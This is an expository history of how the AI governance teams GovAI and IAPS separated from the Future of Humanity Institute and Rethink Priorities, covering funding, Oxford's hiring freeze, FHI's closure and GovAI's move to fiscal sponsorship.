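# How AI governance teams left the Future of Humanity Institute and Rethink Priorities, 2021–2023

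## The two teams and the organizations that housed them

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) study how governments and companies should manage advanced artificial intelligence. GovAI was part of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research institute at the University of Oxford, until it became an independent nonprofit in 2021. IAPS grew out of the AI Governance and Strategy team at Rethink Priorities (RP), a US research nonprofit. RP launched IAPS as a think tank in 2023, and IAPS is still legally part of RP.

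FHI and RP hosted the teams, meaning that each team worked under a larger body with legal, financial and employment authority over it. Oxford and its Faculty of Philosophy, which FHI was part of, held that authority over GovAI. In a spinout, a team leaves its host and operates under its own name. The team may or may not get its own legal entity, and the two cases differ on this point.

### The field

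AI governance is the study and design of the rules, institutions and practices that shape how people develop and use AI. Allan Dafoe, the political scientist who founded GovAI, used "governance" to cover norms and policies as well as institutions and laws (*AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, 2019). His earlier *AI Governance* (2018) treats AI safety as the technical questions of how to build AI, and governance as the institutions and contexts in which people build and use it. For example, a safety researcher might ask how to test a model for dangerous behaviour, while a governance researcher would ask who should have to run the test and who may stop a release if the model fails.

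Much of the work concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. One branch, compute governance, is about using control over AI chips and data centres as a policy tool, as the US did when it restricted semiconductor exports in 2022.

Both organizations had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. By the end of 2018, Hurford and Davis, RP's founders, estimated the movement's resources at hundreds of millions of dollars and millions of hours of work a year. The movement gave the young field of AI governance money, recruits and readers. Dafoe addressed his 2018 agenda to scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who give priority to extreme stakes, and he named effective altruists among them.

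### The Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 as a three-year project, with money from the technology author James Martin through what became the Oxford Martin School. In its first years it had only three salaried researchers besides its director, and they took on some less relevant topics to pay the bills, as Sandberg recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). The early research was largely about the ethics of human enhancement. The focus gradually shifted to risks to humanity's survival, and from about 2010 AI became a major subject. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller on machines that surpass human ability, brought in much more funding.

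FHI had around 40 staff at its height, just before the pandemic. The Faculty of Philosophy restricted FHI's hiring from 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

Anders Sandberg worked at FHI for most of its existence and warns that his history of it is neither unbiased nor complete. His dates and sums are more trustworthy than his account of who was to blame for the institute's troubles. He also writes that FHI took up neglected topics early, tried to show that researchers could make progress on them, and let them go once a field had formed. By that standard, FHI could count GovAI's later departure as a success, even if friction caused it.

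### From a Yale group to an Oxford centre

GovAI grew out of the Global Politics of AI Research Group, which began in 2016 at Yale, where Dafoe was an assistant professor of political science. In July 2017 Yale received two gifts totalling $299,320 for his research. Good Ventures' *Yale University* grant page lists two full-time research assistants, travel and conferences among the costs, and notes that Dafoe would do part of the work at FHI over the following year. The group followed Dafoe, its director, to Oxford, where the Governance of AI Program started in 2017. The move was gradual, and *Governance of AI Programme*, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, still placed him at Yale in the institute's $276,000 grant for the programme.

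In 2018 the programme became the Center (later "Centre") for the Governance of AI, but remained inside FHI. Dafoe wrote in *GovAI Annual Report 2018* that the new name was meant to signal growth. The centre had five full-time researchers and the equivalent of one and a half project managers, along with affiliates at universities such as Yale and ETH Zurich.

Dafoe published the first full version of the centre's research agenda on 27 August 2018, after a draft of July 2017. It named four routes to catastrophe:

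- advanced surveillance and manipulation could entrench totalitarian rule;
- AI could upset the military balance and lead to war between great powers;
- developers could build superhuman systems whose goals conflict with human values;
- competition could force everyone to give up what they value in order to keep pace.

Dafoe treated all four as externalities, harms that fall on people other than those who cause them. Markets handle such harms badly, and these four would cross borders and generations, so he looked to institutions to address them. He added that focusing on extreme risks did not imply that they were probable.

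The agenda divided the research into three clusters. The first, the technical landscape, covers what AI can do, how fast it may advance and how hard it is to make safe. The second, AI politics, covers how firms, governments, publics and researchers deal with one another. The third, ideal governance, covers the arrangements people would choose if they could design them. Dafoe declined to rank the questions and advised researchers to specialize according to their strengths. GovAI credits its own agenda with helping to define the field, and Sandberg likewise writes that the programme and its agenda gave the field a name, a plan and a home.

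### Rethink Priorities and its clients

Marcus A. Davis and Peter Hurford (later Wildeford) founded Rethink Priorities (RP) in January 2018 to help donors and charities decide where their money and time would do the most good. RP chose some of its research questions and took others on commission. Rethink Priorities (2021) reported that it spent about $2.1 million that year and had 28 staff, who spent 61% of their time on animal welfare. Another 23% went to the long-term future department, which would later house AI governance.

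A year later the staff had doubled to 58, and the two areas each took 36% of research time. Rethink Priorities (2022) estimated that it completed about a third of that year's research as a consultancy. From 2021 to mid-2023, its global health team completed 23 commissioned reports for five organizations, and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy ordered 78% of them. Rethink Priorities acknowledged that reliance on a few donors limited the projects it could take on.

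The same client, Open Philanthropy, brought RP into AI governance. In July 2021 it began to support RP's research on the subject through a contract that eventually came to $612,185, and it expected the results to inform its own grantmaking on AI policy. By November RP was hiring a team for this work, and its main goal for long-term research in 2022 was to establish researchers who would take on AI governance projects "on behalf of Open Philanthropy". Unlike Dafoe's group, which had started with an academic's research programme and then found funders, RP's team started with questions from a funder, which was also its first audience.

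### Who must approve what

Suppose a foundation offers a team $500,000 and the team wants to spend part of it on a new researcher. Who must agree depends on the team's legal form. The table shows the usual arrangement for each form.

| | Unit of a university faculty | Fiscally sponsored project | Charity with its own board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who accepts the grant | The university | The sponsoring charity | The charity itself |
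| Who releases the money | University and faculty administrators | The sponsor's finance staff | The charity's own managers |
| Who approves the hire | An appointment panel, within the faculty's limits on posts | The project's leaders, subject to the sponsor's rules | The charity's managers, within a budget that its board approves |
| Who employs the researcher | The university | The sponsor | The charity |
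| Who has the final say | The university's governing bodies | The sponsor's board | The charity's board |

A university unit cannot accept the $500,000, because it is not a legal person. When Open Philanthropy gave £323,646 for Dafoe's research at FHI, it made the gift to the University of Oxford. After the university approved a grant, the money could still be slow to reach the team that would spend it. Sandberg reports that one small grant took 308 emails to reach FHI's account within the faculty, after both the funder and the university had approved it. This was an extreme case, which FHI's staff turned into a joke.

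Academics from outside FHI sat on the panels that appointed its researchers, so candidates had to make sense to people who did not share the institute's interests. According to Sandberg, it was nearly impossible to appoint senior candidates from disciplines other than philosophy. In exchange for accepting such constraints, a unit gets the university's name and payroll, and a supply of doctoral students.

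In fiscal sponsorship, a charity receives money and takes legal responsibility for a project that has no charity of its own. Sponsors in the United States are commonly 501(c)(3) organizations, which are charities exempt from income tax under that section of the tax code. The sponsor normally charges a share of each grant. Rethink Charity, a nonprofit that sponsors projects close to effective altruism, has charged 7% on the first $200,000 and 3.5% on the next $800,000, according to Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Rethink Charity* entry. On those terms, the fee on the $500,000 grant would be $24,500, or 4.9%.

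For that fee, RP helps its sponsored projects with hiring, payroll and finance. The director of Epoch, a research group that forecasts AI progress, says in a testimonial published by RP that the service freed hundreds of hours of work. A sponsor can be much quicker than a university and still hold the same ultimate power over a project, since the contracts and the bank account are in the sponsor's name. IAPS, for example, relies on RP's operations department and answers to RP's board of directors.

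Rethink Priorities (RP) itself began as a project of Rethink Charity. When RP decided to form its own 501(c)(3), it expected the legal separation to take another six to twelve months. Donors could give through Rethink Charity in the meantime.

A charity with its own board can accept the $500,000 and sign the researcher's contract without asking a host, but it must first set up everything a host would have supplied. In its 2021 announcement, GovAI listed its immediate tasks as setting up the organization, forming a board and raising funds. An independent charity also has no larger organization to cover salaries if its money runs out.

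Teams do not always fit one column of the table, because a team can leave its host and still depend on another organization's legal status to receive money. After GovAI left Oxford, for example, it received one grant through another charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism, according to Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI* entry.

### A common funder

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was the main funder of AI governance work at all four organizations. It funds several causes, and it is interested in AI because it believes that governing a dangerous technology can prevent catastrophe. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* cites the Nunn-Lugar program as a precedent. Through that program, the United States helped to secure and dismantle the weapons of the former Soviet Union.

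Open Philanthropy supported the teams early and through every change in their organizational form. It recommended the gifts to Yale and then to Oxford. It gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 grant was the largest donation in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy at that time. Open Philanthropy also paid for RP's first AI governance projects, and a 2024 grant to RP covered IAPS as well as RP's work on animals and global health. Open Philanthropy was itself a spinout. It developed within GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and explained at the time of the split that both sides had concluded they had more to gain apart.

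The same foundation funded both teams before and after they left their hosts, which makes the two cases easier to compare. It also limits what "independence" can mean, because a team could escape its host's hiring rules and remain just as vulnerable to the foundation changing its mind. If a team grew after its spinout, the foundation's growing interest in AI may explain part of the growth.

### Staffing, output and audience

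The teams can be compared before and after they left their host organizations by how many people they employed, what they produced and whom they reached. GovAI's 2018 record provides a starting point and shows where each count can mislead.

The centre's size depends on who counts as a member. The annual report gave five full-time researchers, while Dafoe spoke of "almost a dozen of us" in an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world...* The figures need not conflict, since the centre also had project managers and many affiliates, but comparisons across years have to use the same definition of a member.

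GovAI's count of its research outputs may overstate what its own team did. It counted more than ten for 2018, including a manuscript by Bostrom, who directed FHI, and a survey of AI experts led by a researcher at a separate organization, AI Impacts. A list of RP's publications understates what its staff did, because much of RP's research was confidential advice to clients.

Audience is the hardest to measure, because it is easier to document attention to research than use of it. More than 50 news outlets covered GovAI's 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, and Dafoe spoke at a hearing of the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence, but neither fact shows that anyone made a different decision as a result. RP interviewed the people its research was for to find out whether it had influenced their decisions. It concluded in 2021 that it had improved at least one important decision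 for about half of them and had failed to be useful in the way it hoped for about a quarter. RP promised the interviewees confidentiality, so outsiders cannot check the result.

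## How Oxford's administration limited the Future of Humanity Institute

In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) £13.3 million, but FHI left a large part of it unspent. Sandberg says this was because the Faculty of Philosophy had too little administrative capacity to do the hiring the grant could have paid for, and later froze FHI's hiring. Research institutes spend most of their money on people, so these limits on hiring also limited FHI's spending.

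Nearly all the evidence about these limits, including Sandberg's history, comes from FHI's side. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter of the journalist Tom Ough's book *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), draws mainly on interviews with former staff. Ough also wrote a shorter account, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, for *Asterisk*, a magazine that receives money from Open Philanthropy. Chris Timpson, who became chair of the faculty in 2018, declined to comment to Ough, and the university answered detailed questions with a short general statement. Former staff are good witnesses to the rules and delays they dealt with, but they could only guess at the faculty's motives.

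### Rules on hiring and pay

Bostrom wanted researchers who could work on questions with no settled method, and he preferred people who knew several disciplines. Such candidates first had to satisfy an appointment panel. Sandberg, who had a doctorate in computational neuroscience, did so in 2005. Ough recounts that Sandberg explained some neuroscience to the faculty staff assessing him and told them about his skill at designing websites. They appointed him, so a panel in the philosophy faculty could accept an unusual candidate. Sandberg's complaint about the panels concerns FHI's first years, and he claims only that they constrained some appointments.

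Rules about credentials were harder to work around. Sandberg writes that FHI could not hire anyone without a conventional academic background, such as a postdoctoral post at an elite university. He adds that in some cases this practically prevented FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups. He does not say how many candidates FHI lost this way or which teams wanted to hire them.

FHI's employment practice probably made it even harder to appoint senior researchers from other disciplines. Because Oxford can hardly ever dismiss people, FHI offered contracts of two or three years and then extended them for perhaps 30% of the people it had hired. The philosopher Richard Chappell, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum post that announced Sandberg's report, wrote that mid-career academics, especially those with families, would not leave a tenured post for a temporary one. So even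 if the faculty could arrange a post for an economist with tenure elsewhere, the short contract was a further obstacle.

Large grants did not let FHI pay more, because new staff had to fit into Oxford's pay structure. Bostrom told Ough about a Yale Law School graduate who came as an unpaid intern to do office chores and then became a junior administrator on very low pay. Bostrom thought he could have joined a leading Manhattan law firm. The graduate was Carrick Flynn, who appears in a photograph of the governance programme's members from its launch in 2017. His case shows that FHI could attract able people despite the pay scale, but it had to rely on their willingness to give up income, and recruiting this way loses candidates who cannot afford to do so.

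Hiring was also slow. A former member of Bostrom's team said that FHI once lost a new employee because of the faculty's pace. Bostrom attributed the slowness to a difference in outlook. He said the faculty would hire someone to teach ancient philosophy and, when that person retired 40 years later, hire someone else to do the same. This is a caricature by one party to the quarrel, but a teaching faculty does have to fill much the same posts for decades, whereas FHI changed its subjects every few years and wanted to change its staff along with them.

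### Grants that arrived late or not at all

Flynn was also the administrator who dealt with the 308 emails about one small grant. He confirmed this in a comment on the announcement of Sandberg's report, because he expected readers to think the number was exaggerated. At five minutes an email, the correspondence would have taken about 26 hours, or more than three working days. That much time hardly matters for a large grant, but it can offset much of the benefit of a small one. Neither Flynn nor Sandberg identifies the grant, so it is unclear whether it was for the governance programme.

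FHI was eventually able to use that money, but it could not use a grant for forecasting the Covid-19 pandemic. In 2020 FHI researchers set up the Epidemic Forecasting project, which supplied officials in several governments with custom analysis. According to Sandberg, it reached 10,000 users a day. Jan Kulveit, who led the project, wanted to expand it to produce medium-range forecasts for the whole world, which could have warned governments about a second wave.

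A philanthropic funder offered to pay for the expansion, but it never happened. The university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because some of the money would have gone to software engineers from outside Oxford. Kulveit told Ough that universities process grants on a different timescale from a crisis, and worried that the same would be true of other risks FHI studied.

FHI staff believed that such obstacles led to deaths, but this is hard to establish because better forecasts save lives only if governments act on them. The university's rules did not stop all of FHI's pandemic research. In 2021, Kulveit and several colleagues published a study in *Science* on how well governments' restrictions had worked. The rules were a greater obstacle to a forecasting service that had to grow within weeks and employ non-academics.

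Kulveit wanted to warn about a second wave of Covid, so the offer probably came in the middle of 2020. Ough reports that the hiring freeze began late that year. If so, the university's ordinary procedures obstructed the project before the freeze began, and lifting the freeze would not have removed the problem.

### The freeze on hiring and fundraising

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) wrote in its closing statement that the faculty imposed a freeze on fundraising and hiring "starting in 2020". Ough dates the hiring freeze to late 2020 and attributes it to the university. Effective Altruism Forum user barkbellowroar remembered a freeze or pause that began in 2021 (*barkbellowroar's quick takes*). Late 2020 is the most likely date, since it agrees with FHI's statement and a person writing from memory could easily be off by a few months.

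It is less clear who ordered the freeze. FHI and Sandberg both name the faculty, and they were in a better position to know. The answer matters because moving to another part of Oxford might have freed FHI from a freeze imposed by the faculty alone, but would have helped less if the central university was behind it.

FHI sometimes negotiated exceptions to the freeze. Ough writes that the freeze shocked the institute, but he also reports that some staff had anticipated one. In 2019, staff listed the greatest threats to FHI's survival in a shared document. Many named administrative trouble, and some mentioned a hiring freeze. Bostrom later said he wished he had "pulled the plug" on FHI in 2019 or 2020, when he saw new rules and procedures accumulating. The freeze therefore seems to have followed a year or more of growing restrictions.

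The ban on hiring probably did more harm at first than the ban on fundraising. FHI had received £13.3 million only two years earlier and could pay its existing staff without raising more. An anonymous commenter on Sandberg's report wrote that FHI still had £10 million or more in 2020, but the passage they quoted as support doesn't include that figure.

A hiring freeze can shrink an institute quickly if its staff are on short contracts. Suppose an institute has 30 researchers on three-year contracts, ten of which end each year. If it extends three of those ten, it normally hires seven people to replace those who leave. Under a complete hiring freeze, it would have 23 researchers after one year and 16 after two, without ending any contract early. FHI had adopted short contracts so that it could part with unsuitable staff, but they made it more vulnerable to the freeze.

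FHI shrank from its peak of around 40 staff, and by June 2022, according to Ough, it had the same number as in 2017. The freeze can explain only part of this fall. The governance team, which had become FHI's largest, left in 2021, and barkbellowroar linked many of the departures to its exit. The two causes are hard to separate. If the freeze helped drive the governance team out, it also indirectly caused some of the departures that came with it.

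The remaining administrators came under more strain. Tanya Singh, who held several senior operations posts, sometimes worked 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks. She left in June 2022, and the faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours. That same year, FHI became unable to update its own website.

Every former employee whom Ough interviewed believed that the faculty or the university meant these measures to throttle FHI. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had worked together and had presumably discussed the matter for years. The freeze certainly reduced what FHI could do, but the faculty might have imposed it because FHI generated more paperwork than the faculty could handle.

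### The governance team under the same rules

The direct evidence about the governance team is thin. Sandberg mentions its departure twice, both times writing that it left to escape bureaucracy. In the longer passage, he attributes the restrictions to the faculty's administration. He does not say which restrictions mattered most, and he gives no example of a researcher the team failed to hire or a grant it failed to receive. The detailed cases come from other parts of FHI: Kulveit's Covid project, the Research Scholars Programme (a two-year scheme for young researchers, which could not recruit under the freeze) and the operations staff.

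However, the governance team belonged to the same faculty, so it probably faced the same rules. If it had wanted to hire a former trade official who understood export controls on AI chips, she would probably not have met the credential requirements without an academic career. If she had been a law professor, her discipline would have belonged to another faculty. Even if the team had overcome these obstacles, it could have offered her only a salary on Oxford's scale and a contract of two or three years. From late 2020 it would also have needed an exception to the hiring freeze. A philosopher in his twenties with a good doctorate would have faced fewer of these obstacles, so the rules probably hindered governance research more than much of FHI's other work.

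Until 2020, Oxford's ordinary rules did not stop the AI governance team from growing. Led by Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, it became the largest team at FHI under the same panels and pay scales. The rules may have made its growth slower and more tiring, but only the freeze threatened to end that growth.

### FHI's part in the conflict

Former staff also blame FHI itself. Sandberg admits that the institute did not invest enough in university politics and personal contacts to keep a stable relationship with the faculty. He says it also made serious mistakes several times when communicating with other parts of Oxford, because it misjudged how people there would react. He also thinks FHI kept its informal early structure for too long as it grew. His criticisms are more credible because he loved the institute and otherwise blames the faculty for its decline.

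Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed FHI's administration in its earlier years and dealt with the faculty for four years, is more critical of FHI. He later became the first executive director of a similar centre at Cambridge. In remarks that Ough quotes, he wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". In the comments under Sandberg's report, he added that both sides contributed to the breakdown, and that he expected Bostrom's poor handling of the relationship to prove the largest single cause of the outcome. He also objected to FHI's habit of praising administrators for working extreme hours instead of fixing the system that required them.

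Ó hÉigeartaigh knew the faculty better than most researchers did, but his experience of the relationship dates from long before the freeze. He believes FHI could have repaired it in his time, and thinks he partly did so for a while, but he accepts that this may no longer have been possible later, when both sides were angry. His account is therefore better evidence of how the trouble began than of why the faculty acted in 2020.

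Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had designed and led the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021, while the freeze was in force. He explained his criticism in a letter to Bostrom, which he shared with staff and some of FHI's allies. Ough, who has read the letter, calls its tone gentle. Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that he delegated badly, put little effort into communicating with staff, and put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university, and that the institute had suffered as a result. Somebody else passed the letter to the faculty, which Bostrom believes set FHI back by about a year. The letter is among the best evidence on the dispute because Cotton-Barratt was a senior colleague who hoped to improve FHI and did not yet know it would close.

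The known breaches of procedure were small. The university rebuked FHI staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, and the faculty had to pay the monthly charges. These lapses would hardly justify a freeze on hiring, but each one made work for people who gained nothing from FHI's research. They may have left the faculty's staff with little patience for larger requests.

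FHI also bypassed the faculty by asking Open Philanthropy, its largest donor, to urge Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. From FHI's point of view, this was a sensible use of an influential ally, but staff told Ough that Oxford took it badly.

The underlying problem in these quarrels was FHI's size. It had outgrown the faculty that housed it, attracted more money and attention, and employed many more people from other disciplines than philosophers. Sandberg later described Oxford as a coral reef full of holes where unusual fish could live. In his reflection, quoted in the LessWrong discussion *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, FHI was a fish that had grown too big for its hole and could either stay exposed to predators or enlarge the hole and upset its neighbours.

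Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, said that the faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Bostrom freed his researchers from teaching and, increasingly, from the pressure to publish in journals. This made FHI attractive to its staff, but it also meant that the faculty received less of what it valued in return for administering the institute. An academic from another department had the impression that the philosophers did not think much of FHI. The Global Priorities Institute, a more conventionally academic group in the same faculty, outlasted FHI.

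The problem of size could explain Oxford's limits on FHI without anyone having acted in bad faith. Sandberg blames the faculty's limited capacity for part of the unspent grant, and Bostrom reports that Oxford gave a similar reason for closing FHI, saying it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute. But neither Sandberg nor Ough makes clear why FHI's large grant could not have paid for more administrators in the faculty. The faculty may not have wanted to become an office that mainly served FHI, or there may have been nobody left on good enough terms with both sides to propose hiring them.

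### Failed rescues and closure

Senior staff looked for ways to save the institute. They considered having a chief executive manage it while Bostrom directed the research, joining one of Oxford's colleges, and leaving the university. They also held talks with the Faculty of Physics about a transfer. Staff suspected the philosophy faculty of sabotaging the transfer, but Ough reports no proof. They were reluctant to leave Oxford because they valued their association with it. The governance team could have stayed for the same reason, but by then it had decided to leave.

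In January 2023 Bostrom published a 1996 email in which he had used a racial slur and written that black people were less intelligent than white people. He had learned that a critic was about to release it, and he included an apology. The university suspended him during an investigation and forbade him to contact his colleagues. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere.

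The affair damaged FHI's reputation, but it cannot have caused the freeze, which began more than two years earlier. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *FHI has shut down yesterday* described taking part in a review of FHI's position at Oxford before the controversy and called relations at that time "highly dysfunctional". Bostrom says the university told him, when he asked, that the email had not influenced its decision to close the institute, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

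In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who told him he would have to return his computer. FHI closed on 16 April. At a gathering in an Oxford pub, the philosopher Toby Ord, one of FHI's longest-serving researchers, called the closure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes.

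In a three-sentence statement, which Ough reproduces, Oxford wrote that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and that one such review had led to FHI's closure. It acknowledged FHI's "important contribution to this emerging field" and said it expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work. It did not mention the freeze or say who had made the decision or why.

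Within four months Oxford announced a new Human-Centered AI Lab in the Faculty of Philosophy, with an entirely different staff. The faculty was evidently still willing to house research on the future of AI. Ough assumes that the lab was meant to replace FHI. When the lab was announced, the Centre for the Governance of AI had been working outside the university for more than two years.

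## GovAI's departure from Oxford in 2021

In June 2021 GovAI announced that it was leaving the University of Oxford to become an independent nonprofit. Dafoe, its director, had the chance to take a senior job at DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Oxford would not let him combine that job with his university post.

GovAI relaunched under its own name on 29 October 2021. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity in the same building as FHI, was its new legal host and sponsored it until November 2024. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page on GovAI dates its independence to June 2021, but GovAI had only announced its plans by then.

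### The refused dual appointment

GovAI said in its announcement that, after the opportunity at DeepMind arose, the university told the centre that Dafoe could not hold a dual appointment and that GovAI's status as an Oxford research centre depended on his holding one. GovAI then decided to become a nonprofit. The announcement does not date the offer or the refusal, so both could have come well before June.

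GovAI's place at Oxford depended on Dafoe's appointment there. He was an associate professor at the university when he founded GovAI in 2018, according to Effective Altruism New Zealand's donor page *Support work to ensure that artificial intelligence is used safely*. Oxford probably wanted one of its own senior academics to head the centre, and Dafoe's move would have left GovAI without one. The other researchers did not all have to leave. In October 2021, FHI still had an AI governance team, and its head, Ben Garfinkel, was also running GovAI.

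GovAI did not say why the university refused. Oxford may have seen a conflict of interest in Dafoe working for an AI company while directing research on how to govern such companies. Or it may have applied a general rule about outside jobs, regardless of what GovAI studied.

Dafoe could have turned DeepMind down, or another academic could have taken over the centre. GovAI did not say whether it considered either option. A new director from outside Oxford would have needed an exception to the hiring freeze. Even before the freeze, FHI had struggled to appoint senior people from other disciplines.

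### Two accounts of the cause

Sandberg attributes the governance team's departure to the faculty's bureaucracy and does not mention the DeepMind job. In its announcement, GovAI says the refused appointment prompted the move and mentions administration only as background.

The announcement partly reconciles the two. GovAI wrote that it had previously considered setting up a nonprofit to support people who work on AI governance, partly because of the "much lower administrative overhead". The team therefore already saw Oxford's administration as a burden, and had less reason to put up with it once the centre was going to lose its Oxford status anyway.

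This only partly supports Sandberg. A nonprofit to support the field could have been a second organization that worked alongside the Oxford centre, and GovAI did not write that it had planned to leave. The overhead had not driven GovAI out by the time DeepMind became interested in Dafoe. GovAI also gave a reason unrelated to bureaucracy. Most of its members worked at other universities, companies and think tanks, so one university was no longer an obvious home for them.

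Both accounts come from people with reasons to tell the story in a particular way. When GovAI made its announcement, it still needed Oxford's cooperation, because it expected five people from FHI to be prominently involved in the new organization "pending university approval". It therefore had a reason to avoid criticizing the university's administrators in public. Sandberg wrote in 2024, after the faculty had closed FHI, and GovAI's earlier departure fits well with his account of the institute being stifled.

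Garfinkel's note in GovAI's annual report, published on 5 January 2022, is useful because he wrote it after the exit but long before FHI closed. He wrote that leaving Oxford had made GovAI more flexible in hiring, fundraising, managing its operations and developing programmes. The faculty had frozen both hiring and fundraising. Garfinkel was describing a result of the move, not a motive for it, and he also thanked Oxford for an excellent first home. But he put these gains first, probably because the team had felt the restrictions before it left.

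The refused appointment probably decided when GovAI left, and the administrative burden helps explain why it did not try harder to stay. The accounts conflict only if Sandberg meant that the team would have left in 2021 without the DeepMind offer, and he gives no evidence for that. The team might well have left later anyway, since the freeze continued until FHI closed.

Sandberg blames the administration of the Faculty of Philosophy for the bureaucratic restrictions, while GovAI attributes the refusal to the university. The refusal may therefore not be one of the restrictions Sandberg describes.

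### A temporary sponsor

Three staff members, Markus Anderljung, Alexis Carlier and Anne le Roux, did much of the work of separating GovAI from Oxford. Over several months they completed the departure, arranged a fiscal sponsor, reorganized the management and built a new website.

GovAI's sponsor was the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that later renamed itself Effective Ventures while one of its projects kept the old name. When GovAI relaunched, it called the sponsorship temporary.

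GovAI later explained that Garfinkel, as director, made the final decisions within GovAI, except those that belonged to one of two boards. The sponsor's board of trustees had legal authority over GovAI. GovAI's own advisory board made non-binding recommendations, which GovAI promised to follow. The advisory board was to become GovAI's board of trustees once GovAI was a charity in its own right.

If Garfinkel had wanted to accept a large grant that the advisers thought would compromise GovAI's research, they could have reminded him of GovAI's promise, but they could not have blocked the grant or dismissed him. The sponsor's trustees could have done either, but they were also responsible for a careers service, a donation platform and several other projects, so they had much less time for GovAI than a dedicated board would have had.

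The first advisory board consisted of Dafoe, Ajeya Cotra, Tasha McCauley, Helen Toner and FHI philosopher Toby Ord. McCauley was also a trustee of the sponsor until March 2024, according to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024* (2024). So was Claire Zabel, who worked for Open Philanthropy, GovAI's main funder. Eli Rose, also of Open Philanthropy, joined the sponsor's board a month before Zabel left.

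An Open Philanthropy employee therefore sat on the board that had legal authority over GovAI. Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025) disclosed that Rose and Zabel had significant influence over some of the foundation's grants to the charity's projects, but did not name the projects. The charity asked trustees to declare any conflicts of interest at the start of every board meeting.

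In practice GovAI seems to have had considerable freedom. It described itself as operating autonomously from the sponsor's other projects, and the trustees left daily decisions to each project's director. The trustees adopted a formal scheme for delegating these powers only in early 2023, more than a year after GovAI arrived, so until then its freedom presumably depended on less formal understandings.

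### The first $3.8 million

GovAI raised $3.8 million in 2021 to support its work over the following years. It thanked five sources:

- Open Philanthropy;
- the Center for Emerging Risk Research;
- the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, who gave through the Survival and Flourishing Fund;
- an anonymous donor, who gave through an organization called Effective Giving;
- the Long-Term Future Fund.

Open Philanthropy probably supplied most of the money. *General Support of Centre for the Governance of AI*, a page in the secondary database Longterm Wiki, lists a $2.5 million grant from the foundation in December 2021. If GovAI included that grant in its total, the grant made up about two thirds of the year's fundraising. According to the Forum's topic page, by July 2022 Open Philanthropy had contributed almost $3 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund more than $600,000, and Effective Altruism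 Funds more than $170,000.

Effective Altruism Funds, which includes the Long-Term Future Fund, was also a project of GovAI's sponsor. GovAI therefore depended on one charity for both a grant that made up a small part of its income and the legal right to receive it.

### What did not change

GovAI relaunched from Trajan House, an Oxford office building where its new sponsor had its registered office. FHI had moved there in 2021, so GovAI's researchers could still meet their old colleagues every day.

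The leadership overlapped as well. When Garfinkel became GovAI's acting director, he was still a research fellow at Oxford's FHI, where he led the AI governance team, and for a time he worked for both organizations. He had also belonged to the Yale group from which GovAI developed.

If Oxford let Garfinkel run an outside nonprofit while he was a research fellow, it evidently did not object to every second job. It may have refused Dafoe because it objected to DeepMind in particular, or because of the greater demands of a senior post. But Garfinkel's arrangement may have been a short transition that Oxford would not have accepted permanently.

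By October, everyone from FHI whom GovAI had named in June had a place in the new organization. Besides Garfinkel and Ord, they included Carlier as head of strategy, le Roux as operations manager, and the researcher Toby Shevlane, who was about to join. GovAI kept its mission and most of its activities, including research seminars and a twice-yearly fellowship for junior researchers.

GovAI also planned activities it had not run at Oxford, including an annual conference and prizes for student research. It wanted to expand its advice to policymakers and considered making grants. It said it would experiment for the next two years or so and might stop activities that did not seem to have enough effect.

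### The dispute over DeepMind

In June, GovAI had expected Dafoe to help lead the nonprofit while he worked at DeepMind. An Effective Altruism Forum user called ofer commented on the announcement, asking whether GovAI would continue to study how states should regulate AI companies. Regulation could affect Alphabet's share price, ofer wrote, so there seemed to be a severe conflict of interest over anything GovAI did "(or avoids doing)" on the subject.

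The commenter, ofer, pointed to GovAI's research agenda, which includes the question of what legal and other tools a state could use to close or control AI companies. ofer asked how it would influence this research if one of GovAI's leaders worked for DeepMind.

A representative of GovAI agreed that such conflicts needed careful management and promised that research on regulation would continue. The representative wrote that most of GovAI's policy work so far had been cautious and had seldom judged whether there should be more or less regulation. GovAI had not yet decided on its rules but expected to adopt several safeguards. Dafoe would share the leadership, and no single sector (industry, policy or academia) would have a majority on the board. People with a clear conflict would take no part in the decision concerned, so Dafoe would presumably have to stay out if, for example, GovAI ranked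 AI companies by how responsibly they behaved.

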